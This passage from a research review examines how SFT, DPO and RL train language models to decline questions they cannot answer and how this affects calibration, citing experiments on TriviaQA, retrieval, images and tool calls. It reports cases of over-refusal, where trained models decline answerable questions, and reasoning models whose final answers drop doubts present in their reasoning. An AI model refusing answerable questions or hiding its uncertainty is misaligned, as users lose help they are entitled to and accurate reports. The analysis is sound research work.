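The measurements behind K-DPO have more support than its training results. Several groups have found that models' tool calls correspond poorly to whether they need the tool, but the later papers discussed here do not repeat the training. Li and colleagues, who cite Zeng and colleagues' analysis, object that recent work mostly studies unnecessary calls. Their benchmark includes tasks that require a tool, tasks that need none, and tasks that mix the two. Testing K-DPO on it would show whether a model that makes fewer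 unnecessary calls also starts to miss necessary ones.

Some models trained with RL cut useful tool calls along with useless ones, and *CARE-PO* (November 2026) mentions a recent proposal to address this by rewarding individual calls. It also notes that researchers usually count calls over a whole solution and seldom identify which step was redundant. K-DPO has the same weakness. Its pairs compare whole solutions, so the loss can penalise the useful calls in a rejected solution as well as the needless ones.

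## Training models to decline questions they cannot answer

A model without tools can only answer from memory or decline. Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of teaching Llama-2-7b-chat to make this choice, and later studies of images and retrieved documents reuse much of their design.

### The Idk experiment

The researchers used questions from TriviaQA and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference text. They classed a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, and 45% of the 11,313 test questions met that standard. Their training set, called Idk for "I don't know", pairs each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and each unknown question with a fixed refusal sentence.

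The researchers trained one copy of the model on this whole set with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For direct preference optimisation (DPO), they first fine-tuned another copy on half of the set, then sampled its responses to the other half to build the preference pairs described earlier. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to reproduce the refusal sentence accurately, so they added an SFT term with a weight of 0.01.

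They also trained a reward model on pairs of this kind and used it in two ways. First, they trained the language model to earn higher rewards using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm. Second, they used best-of-ten sampling, which meant sampling ten responses to each question from the fine-tuned model, without training it further, and keeping the one with the highest reward. The baseline was the original model with an instruction to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

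The table gives percentages of all test questions. The truthful rate is the sum of right answers and correct refusals. Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, was not used in training.

| | TriviaQA: right answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate | Natural Questions: right answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
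| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |

The SFT model declined 43% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer. On both datasets, all three preference methods produced more correct answers and fewer correct refusals than SFT. This raised the truthful rate on TriviaQA but lowered it on Natural Questions.

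### Better judgement or a moved threshold

To separate the two, we need to know how many known questions each model declined. Cheng and colleagues give this figure for SFT, and we can estimate it for DPO. If every answer to a known question was right, the SFT model must have been right on about 32% of the unknown questions it answered. If the same was true of the DPO model, the sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c* defined earlier are as follows. A negative *c* means that the model tends to decline.

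| TriviaQA | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84% | 43% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| DPO | 70% | about 24% | about 1.2 | about 0.1 |

By this estimate, DPO made the model more likely to answer but no better at telling known questions from unknown ones. The result doesn't depend much on the 32% figure, since any value from 20% to 40% gives DPO a *d′* between 1.4 and 1.1. The instruction alone gives about 0.5 on the same assumptions, so the training as a whole taught the model something about what it knows, and SFT was enough to do this.

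A shift in the threshold for answering also explains the result on Natural Questions, where the model knew the answers to only a quarter of the questions. At the rates measured on TriviaQA for known and unknown questions, the truthful rate would fall by 2.6 points from SFT to DPO, and it actually fell by 3.4. *Purging the Gray Zone* notes that refusal training can leave models too cautious or too ready to answer, and here the same model could be either, depending on the questions.

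The truthful rate treats a wrong answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. By the estimate above, wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 6% of all questions under SFT to about 11% under DPO, while right answers rose by 10.7 percentage points. If a right answer scores 1 point, DPO is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2 points. At a penalty of 3, the overcautious SFT model would score higher. The ten-out-of-ten labels, however, make sense only when the penalty is much larger than 2.

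The comparison also has a confound. The SFT model was trained on the full set, but DPO started from a model trained on half of it, and the main results don't include that starting model. Some of the difference between the SFT and DPO models may have existed before DPO began.

Adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.01 raised the DPO model's truthful rate on TriviaQA from 66.14% to 77.89%. Without the term, the model did worse than the original model with an instruction. Weights from 0.1 to 1 gave 75.6% to 76.7%, slightly less than 0.01 did. But when a question needed only five right answers out of ten to be labelled as known, the term lowered the rate by about two points. Some of its benefit under the stricter labels may come from the grading, which recognised refusals only in one fixed wording and would have counted any others as wrong answers. The DPO model did sometimes reword its refusals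 when asked about invented entities.

### Stricter labels and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with labelling thresholds from one right answer in ten to all ten. At higher thresholds, the models gave fewer right answers but more correct refusals, and the truthful rate rose. They conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful. But if the test labels used the same threshold as the training labels, as seems likely, the scoring changed too. A model that declined everything would score 55% under the strictest labels and less under looser ones, because fewer questions would count as unknown.

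A strict threshold may also cause over-refusal by assigning opposite labels to questions that the model represents similarly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* attributes over-refusal partly to such conflicts, and proposes using the model's certainty as well as its accuracy to build the training data.

The Idk researchers also tested a method that doesn't fix the threshold in advance. They combined the training sets from all ten thresholds and put a confidence level in front of each question, so that a user could ask the same model to be more or less cautious. With SFT alone, the model at its most cautious setting reached a truthful rate of 72.30% on Natural Questions, the highest of any method, and 75.91% on TriviaQA.

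In another test, Llama was trained on labels that described another model's knowledge. Its truthful rate fell from 74.75% to 69.0% with labels for Mistral-7B and to 61.9% with labels for Baichuan2-7B.

| Source of the labels | Right answers, share of all questions | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.6% | 43% | 84% | 1.2 |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 61% | 92% | 1.1 |
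| Baichuan | 8.9% | 81% | 97% | 1.0 |

They take this as evidence that a model needs labels made from its own answers. The loss in correct answers is large, but most of it seems to come from how many refusals the borrowed sets contained rather than which questions they were attached to. Both sets marked many more questions as unknown, and sensitivity fell only slightly with Mistral's labels. A borrowed set with corrected proportions might have done much less harm, but nobody tried this in the experiment.

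### When the model also has retrieved passages

A model that uses retrieval should decline a question only if the answer is neither in its weights nor in the retrieved passages. Sun and colleagues therefore sorted questions into four groups, by whether the model knew the answer and whether the passages provided it. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it answered correctly all ten times it was asked without passages. GPT-4o judged whether the three retrieved Wikipedia passages contained or implied the answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 examples.

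| | The passages contain the answer | The passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows it** | Chosen: the correct answer. Rejected: a refusal | Chosen: the correct answer. Rejected: a refusal, or a wrong answer given with the unhelpful passages |
| **The model does not know it** | Chosen: the correct answer. Rejected: a refusal, or a wrong answer given with or without the passages | Chosen: a refusal. Rejected: a wrong answer given with or without the passages, or the correct answer |

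The starting models had already learned to cope with irrelevant passages, and as a side effect they almost never declined to answer. They were then trained on 10,000 pairs of responses, using the sum of three losses. The DPO loss trained the model to prefer the chosen response in each pair to the rejected one, an SFT loss with a weight of 1 made the chosen response more likely, and a classification loss with a weight of 0.5 trained the model to predict which of the four groups the question belonged to.

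The researchers report an accuracy that includes justified refusals. It rose from 46.2% to 64.1% for Llama-2-7B, from 51.6% to 64.8% for Llama-2-13B and from 46.1% to 65.5% for Llama-3-8B. Their other figures allow us to work out what the models did with every hundred questions:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before and after | 46 → 42 | 54 → 22 | 0 → 36 |
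| Llama-2-13B, before and after | 52 → 49 | 48 → 26 | 0 → 24 |
| Llama-3-8B, before and after | 43 → 46 | 53 → 22 | 4 → 32 |

For Llama-2-7B, giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. For Llama-3-8B, the method reduced wrong answers by more than half with no net loss of right ones.

Here the preference pairs did seem to improve the model's judgement. SFT on the same questions made Llama-2-7B decline 81% of the unanswerable questions, but also 56% of the answerable ones. The full method lowered these rates to 65% and 21%, raising *d′* from 0.7 to 1.2. However, putting three worked examples in the SFT model's prompt raised its *d′* to 1.1 with no further training, and its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 59.7%. So the SFT model had learned more about its limits than its behaviour without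 the examples showed, and adding the preference pairs gave only about four points more accuracy than prompting the SFT model well. These results come from a single run.

### What each part contributed

The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time from the Llama-2-7B version.

| Removed | Accuracy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
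| Nothing | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| DPO loss | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% |
| SFT term | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Classification loss | 63.1% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| All pairs from the unanswerable group | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0% |
| All wrong answers used as rejected responses | 58.2% | 68.5% | 38.5% |

Without the SFT term, the model hardly ever declined and gave fewer correct answers. The starting model never refused, so the refusal sentence must have been very improbable, and the DPO loss can fall without making that sentence much more likely. Sun and colleagues observed that DPO alone tended to make rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. In the Idk experiment, the model had learned the refusal sentence through SFT before DPO began, and a far smaller SFT term was enough.

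The labels were much worse when they were based on only the passages or only the model's internal knowledge. When the researchers taught the model to decline whenever the passages lacked the answer, regardless of what it already knew, accuracy was 58.9%. Using only internal knowledge gave 45.8%, slightly below the starting model's accuracy.

The quality of refusals, measured by the balance of precision and recall, improved as the share of training examples with refusal as the chosen response rose to 70%, then fell as the model began to decline too much. With each increase, the model correctly answered fewer of the questions that could be answered only from its memory or only from the passages. A share of 70% is about twice the true proportion of unanswerable questions, which was 34% for Llama-2-7B. A model that never declines probably needs a higher share of refusal examples than the real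 mix of questions would provide. Training on 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on 10,000, but using a fifth of the data worked much worse.

The balance between answering and declining did not carry over well to a harder task. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the model trained on simpler questions declined 77% of the unanswerable ones, but its correct answers fell from 27% of all questions to 18%. Testing only refusals would have missed this drop. Training on HotpotQA itself raised correct answers to 31%.

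### Rejecting a correct answer

In some of the pairs for unanswerable questions, a refusal is ranked above the correct answer. Sun and colleagues reason that a model that gives correct answers without support may learn to speculate. Their scoring also counts a correct answer to one of these questions as a failure, so the "wrong answers" in the table of outcomes above include any that happened to be right.

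This is a reasonable rule for when to answer. A model that would be right one time in ten should decline, even though it would occasionally guess correctly. But DPO changes the probability of a particular text, so these pairs make true statements less likely, as in the earlier Tay Bridge example.

The harm depends on how well the model knows the answer. A single miss in ten attempts puts a question outside internal knowledge, so the group includes facts that the model recalls nine times in ten. For these, the pairs lower the probability of an answer the model mostly knows. For facts the model does not know, the correct answer is usually improbable already. Lowering the probability of improbable responses causes the most squeezing, which can make the model's most probable wrong answer even more likely. The pairs that reject wrong answers should offset some of this.

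No ablation removes only the pairs that reject a correct answer, so the effect of those pairs is unknown. When the researchers removed all the wrong answers, the correct answer was the only rejected response left in this group, and the model still declined 38.5% of the unanswerable questions. But the SFT term alone could explain that. It would be safer to leave these pairs out, since the model's own mistakes provide plenty of rejected responses, or at least to check whether accuracy without passages falls after training.

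### Questions about images

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the Idk design to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They used clear pictures and questions that need outside knowledge, such as who designed a bridge, so that a failure would usually mean the model lacked the fact rather than couldn't see the object. They labelled a question as known if at least seven of the model's ten answers were right, and chose a mix of 60% known and 40% unknown questions.

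After SFT, they trained separate copies with DPO, ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss), and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which has no reference model. They tested each model with the question alone, then with an added instruction to admit ignorance and two worked examples. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results as percentages of all questions.

| | Question alone: right answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate | With instruction and examples: right answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
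|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 66.5 |

The abstract reports an improvement in the truthful rate from 57.9% for the untrained model to 67.3% with CPO, both given the instruction and examples. With the question alone, SFT had the highest truthful rate by seven points, and it led by a similar margin in the 13-billion-parameter model. The instruction made the SFT models overcautious. ORPO had the best result with the instruction, at 76.6% for the larger model against 67.3% for SFT.

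All three preference methods reduced over-refusal, but DPO also removed most of the refusals that SFT had taught. After DPO, the smaller model declined 14% of unknown questions, down from 82%. Three things may have contributed. First, the refusal was the rejected response in 60% of the pairs. Second, the same sentence was the chosen response in other pairs, which Razin and colleagues found makes displacement worse. Third, the DPO loss had no SFT term, while ORPO's loss has one and ORPO kept more refusals. The drop resembles what happened without the SFT term in the two text experiments, but the researchers did not test DPO with the term added.

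Results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions not used in training, are better evidence of improved judgement. Models trained with ORPO and SFT declined the same share of unknown questions, to within half a percentage point, but those trained with ORPO answered 28.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 24.0% for SFT. A change in how readily a model declines would not by itself produce that difference.

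Song and colleagues also forced the ORPO model to produce the refusal sentence and measured the probability it assigned to the words. The average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The gap between the two widened from 0.08 to 0.13, which they regard as proof that the model has internalised its limits. However, the refusal also became more probable on questions the model could answer, where the log-probability rose by 0.12, compared with 0.17 on unknown ones.

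On questions about blurred photographs where no answer was possible, the model trained with DPO declined 82.8%, the model trained with SFT declined 95.6%, and the untrained model declined about 84%. A model that declined every question would score 100% on this test, so the test can show whether training made a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions, but not whether the model also declines questions it could answer.

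The wording of the refusal may also matter. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of refusal for DPO training on unsafe requests. Human-written refusals were improbable under the fine-tuned model, and training on them made it refuse too often and caused forgetting. Refusals that the model wrote itself, under a system prompt instructing it to refuse, had neither effect. A fixed sentence written by researchers could cause the same problems when a model is trained to decline questions it cannot answer, although the reason for refusing is different.

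### Irrelevant documents and over-refusal

DPO can almost eliminate over-refusal when answerable and unanswerable questions are easy to tell apart. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model about Australian court judgments and told it to answer only from the text provided and otherwise decline. Before DPO, the model declined 53.2% of questions even when it had the right text. It answered nearly all of these once the instruction to decline was removed, so it could find the answers. After DPO, it declined only 1.5% of questions with the right text, while its refusals with the wrong text rose from 87.3% to 99.3%.

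The wrong texts came from random, unrelated documents, so the model could have learned to check whether a text matched the question's topic without judging whether it contained enough to answer it. A real search engine returns documents on the right topic that may still lack the answer. When the researchers tested the whole system with retrieved passages, the similarity of answers to the references rose only slightly, from 0.848 to 0.866, and better retrieval accounted for some of that.

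Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used harder distractors, chosen because they resembled the question. Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it could answer from its own knowledge when it was given no documents, but it declined 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant documents.

They tried to correct this by fine-tuning rather than DPO. R-tuning teaches a model to decline questions it gets wrong without documents. In-context fine-tuning puts documents in the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant documents and taught the model to answer when its own knowledge was enough and otherwise decline. Another mixed relevant and irrelevant documents and always taught the correct answer. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and whether it was right, so lower is better.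 The known and unknown columns combine the paper's refusal figures.

| Ten irrelevant documents | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Accuracy, counting justified refusals | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 37% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
| R-tuning | 68% | 76% | 45.7% | 0.408 |
| In-context, irrelevant documents only | 27% | 58% | 62.0% | 0.216 |
| In-context, mixed documents | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 |

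R-tuning nearly doubled both warranted and unwarranted refusals. Accuracy rose because the model declined more of the questions it should have declined, but it had learned little about which questions those were, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. The model with the best Brier score never declined a question. Better refusal and better calibration did not go together, so a developer can't infer one from measuring the other.

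Better refusals also did not guarantee more right answers. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, the untrained model had an accuracy of 86.3% and never declined. The version trained on irrelevant documents had an accuracy of 78.7% and declined 23% of questions, often ignoring a document that would have helped. It had learned to answer from memory and decline if it could not, which is the wrong policy when a retrieved document contains the answer. Sun and colleagues avoid teaching this policy by including training pairs where only the passages contain the answer. They did not measure calibration.

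Zhou and colleagues reduced needless refusals further without more training. They first checked whether the model was confident without the documents, and applied a confidence cut-off for declining only if neither its memory nor the documents seemed to support an answer. In a test where all the documents were again irrelevant, this cut needless refusals to 17.6% and raised accuracy to 72.9% for the model trained on irrelevant documents.

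### What later training does to refusals

Developers usually run DPO partway through a longer series of training stages, so later stages may undo what it teaches models about declining questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Tülu 3, an open series of models with a saved copy after each stage. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It counts a response as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, even without saying "I don't know".

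Tülu's abstention improved through SFT and DPO in most categories. The exception was questions with missing context, where it fell sharply during SFT. Abstention then fell after the final stage, which used RL to reward verifiably correct answers to mathematics problems and following instructions. The 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Tülu's preference pairs covered general helpfulness, not knowledge boundaries, so DPO improved abstention without being aimed at it.

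Training for reasoning had a similar drawback. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. Its reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

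Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a reward for correctness pushes models towards definite answers. A refusal never earns this reward, so it scores no better than a wrong guess, as under ordinary marking. But RL does not have to reduce refusals. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined in the SimpleQA comparison, and an RL reward can account for refusals. *REIN* (2026), for example, penalises unnecessary ones. A developer who trains refusals with DPO and then runs RL for correctness should measure refusals again afterwards.

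Safety training can also interfere with teaching models to decline questions they cannot answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared six models' internal activations when they refused for lack of knowledge and when they refused harmful requests. They matched each question with a similar one that the model should answer, and calculated the average shift in activations between the two. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

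The order of training mattered too. Fine-tuning for safety first and knowledge refusals second substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers to factual questions. The reverse order preserved both and still taught the two kinds of refusal. These models were trained by fine-tuning, not DPO. The safety data came from a project designed partly to reduce needless refusals, so training on it last may have corrected some of the over-refusal from the knowledge stage.

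## Effects on calibration and stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues' retrieval experiment showed that a model can get better at refusing without becoming better calibrated. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on confidence separately from its effect on refusals.

### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

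The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15.

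The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer adds 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, while a wrong answer adds 0.81 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

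| The same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Confidence of 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Confidence of 99% and 95% | 0.37 | 0.369 | 0.71 |

The second row has a perfect ECE but no ranking, while the third has a poor ECE and the same ranking as the first. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures for this reason.

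ECE has two other weaknesses. It needs many answers per bin, because even a perfectly calibrated model can't get exactly 90% of five answers right. It can also fall because accuracy rises, with no change in the model's confidence. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15, while its AUROC stays at 0.5.

### Probabilities, words and actions

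Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, what it writes, or what it does. For a multiple-choice question, they rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to one. This doesn't work well for free text, because a model can word the same fact in many ways, so the probability of one wording doesn't measure how likely the fact is to be right. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) therefore ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

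A model generates its stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", as text, and it need not match the probability the model assigns to its answer. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in three models. The average rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.34, so higher stated confidence often did not come with a higher probability.

Answering without help also expresses confidence, but only coarsely, because a model may answer unaided whether it is 80% or 99% confident. Zeng and colleagues attribute tool overuse to two calibration failures: models underestimate what they know, and they treat a tool's success as nearly certain. However, they infer both failures mainly from the models' tool calls. A model could also call a tool out of habit, because earlier training rewarded tool use, regardless of how likely it thinks it is to answer correctly alone.

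### Why DPO pushes probabilities to extremes

Suppose answer A is right for 70% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and answer B is right for the rest. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the right answers has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 70%, which is also the calibrated value.

Now suppose a developer makes preference pairs from the same questions, so that A beats B in 70% of them. As in the earlier 70% example, the best fit under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by (7/3)^(1/β). If the reference model was already calibrated at 70%, this moves it away from the right value:

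| β | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

With β = 1 and a reference model with no preference between the answers, the result would be the correct 70%, but developers usually set β much lower and start from a model that already has a preference. If A wins every time, the DPO loss has no finite target, so minimising it never settles at a probability that matches accuracy. IPO addresses this weakness. Stopping training early makes the probabilities less extreme than in the table, and likelihood displacement can shift some of the probability to a third answer.

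Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that what they call preference collapse spreads to questions outside the preference data, so that a model given four options puts most of its probability on one, whether or not that option is right.

DPO may also make models worse at detecting their own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO. Two versions trained with DPO were more accurate but flagged only 44.7% and 46.3% of their errors. These figures don't include how often each model wrongly flagged a correct answer, so DPO may only have made the models flag fewer answers overall.

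### Restoring calibration after alignment

Xiao and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets on general knowledge, medicine and science. Three of the models had been trained with DPO, and the fourth, Vicuna, with reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback.

Their fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is SFT on the correct answer letters for 3,000 other questions from the same datasets. They compared it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a constant chosen on held-out questions. For example, if two options have probabilities of 95% and 5%, dividing their scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 81% and 19%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

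| | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Fine-tuning cut calibration error by 65% to 88% and slightly raised accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. The ECE figures in the table cover only the option each model chose. When Xiao and colleagues checked the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling had the lower error for every model. On ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning gave a much lower ECE for OLMo and Mistral but no improvement over temperature scaling for the other two models.

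A second version of the repair also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The algorithm sorts questions into bins by the model's current confidence, measures accuracy in each bin, and uses that accuracy as the target for the model's confidence. This version raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, with an ECE between 0.047 and 0.099. On ARC-Challenge it was about as accurate as the simpler version, so a large part of the gain may be specific to the three training datasets.

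Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions with a critical accuracy, the highest that a perfectly calibrated model could reach. A model below this limit can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but above it some calibration error is unavoidable. Nobody knows how to calculate the limit for a real model, so a developer can't tell in advance which side a model is on. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration did appear when they used each part of the second version alone. SFT without the penalty gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration, so SFT can cause miscalibration too. Training with only the penalty brought the ECE close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing.

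The study is better evidence on how to repair calibration than on how much DPO damages it. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models and passed over the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was already fairly well calibrated. They plotted ECE after each training stage for one model, but their main comparisons start from models that were already aligned.

Temperature scaling can adjust the reported confidence without changing the weights, which is another reason to try it first on a model that has learned refusals or tool use through DPO. Further fine-tuning could weaken those behaviours, and Xiao and colleagues checked only that their repair preserved ordinary chat quality.

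### SFT, RL and DPO on the same tasks

Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and the RL algorithm GRPO. The data came from seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and reading comprehension, and included examples of judging whether an answer was right. Each method ran for 1,600 steps, but each DPO step used half as many examples as an SFT step.

| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
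|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that SFT restores reliable confidence, while RL and DPO degrade it. The evidence for this degradation is weak. ECE fell on all seven tasks after DPO. They attribute this to better accuracy, but on TriviaQA, both with and without supporting documents, ECE fell even though accuracy also fell slightly. Average AUROC fell because of GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81.

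The pairs for GSM8K and TriviaQA were also unusual because the rejected response was an empty string. A model can satisfy such a pair by writing anything, so only the separate pairs on judging answers could teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Using the model's own mistakes as the rejected responses might have given a different result.

The starting model was already extremely confident, probably because its developers had trained it with RL. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Nine of the groups averaged 100% confidence, to three decimal places, both before and after DPO. After DPO, accuracy in those nine groups ranged from 76% to 96%. After SFT, confidence rose gradually from 61% in the lowest group to 99% in the highest, and accuracy rose from 58% to 99%.

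The extreme confidence scores included some that were too low as well as some that were too high. On TriviaQA after DPO, the groups making up the least confident two-fifths of answers had an average confidence of 0%, but between 14% and 27% of the answers in each group were right. DPO therefore left an existing problem in place. This experiment can't show whether DPO would have harmed the calibration of a well-calibrated model.

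Xie and colleagues' repair was a round of SFT after RL. Where a task required free text, they trained the model on its own correct solutions. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%. The repair slightly lowered accuracy, from 54.2% to 52.5%, on TriviaQA without documents, the task closest to a test of internal knowledge.

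Better calibration made it practical to use a confidence threshold to decide when to retrieve. Xie and colleagues gave the model TriviaQA's documents only when its confidence was below a chosen level. With the original model, raising that level from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to just 31%, because hardly any confidence scores fell between the two levels. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. Retrieving for 58% of questions raised accuracy by 18.8 points out of a possible 19.8, compared with about 11 points if the same number of questions had been chosen at random.

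The SFT model was only slightly better than the original model at choosing which questions to look up. It gained 8.3 points by retrieving for 19% of questions, while the original model gained 7.9 points by retrieving for 22%. The main benefit was that a developer could set the threshold according to the price of a search. The DPO model was not given this test.

Two other papers suggest that more than one measure is needed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard RL with confidence rewards improved ECE and the Brier score but worsened AUROC. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives uncertain pairs less weight during DPO and reports a lower ECE and Brier score than plain DPO. It calculates both scores partly from a verifier's probabilities and a judge's confidence, so they are weak evidence about the confidence the trained model itself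 would express.

### LACIE and the listener model

DPO can also improve confidence if the pairs compare how sure the responses sound. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, built such pairs with two language models, a speaker and a listener:

1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and expresses its confidence in words.
2. The researchers remove the answer itself from each response, so that the listener has to judge the tone.
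3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, gives a probability of accepting the hidden answer. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
4. The researchers compare the listener's decision with the reference answer and pair up responses to the same question.

A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects tie for best. A right answer that the listener rejects ranks next, and a wrong answer that it accepts ranks last. The final set had 13,785 pairs, split equally among five kinds of comparison. In one kind, a hesitant wrong answer ranks above a hesitant right one. That is consistent with rewarding honest confidence, but it also makes the model less likely to produce some true statements.

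The table compares models before and after this training. ECE and AUROC describe the listener's probability of acceptance, and ECE leaves out refusals.

| | ECE | AUROC | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
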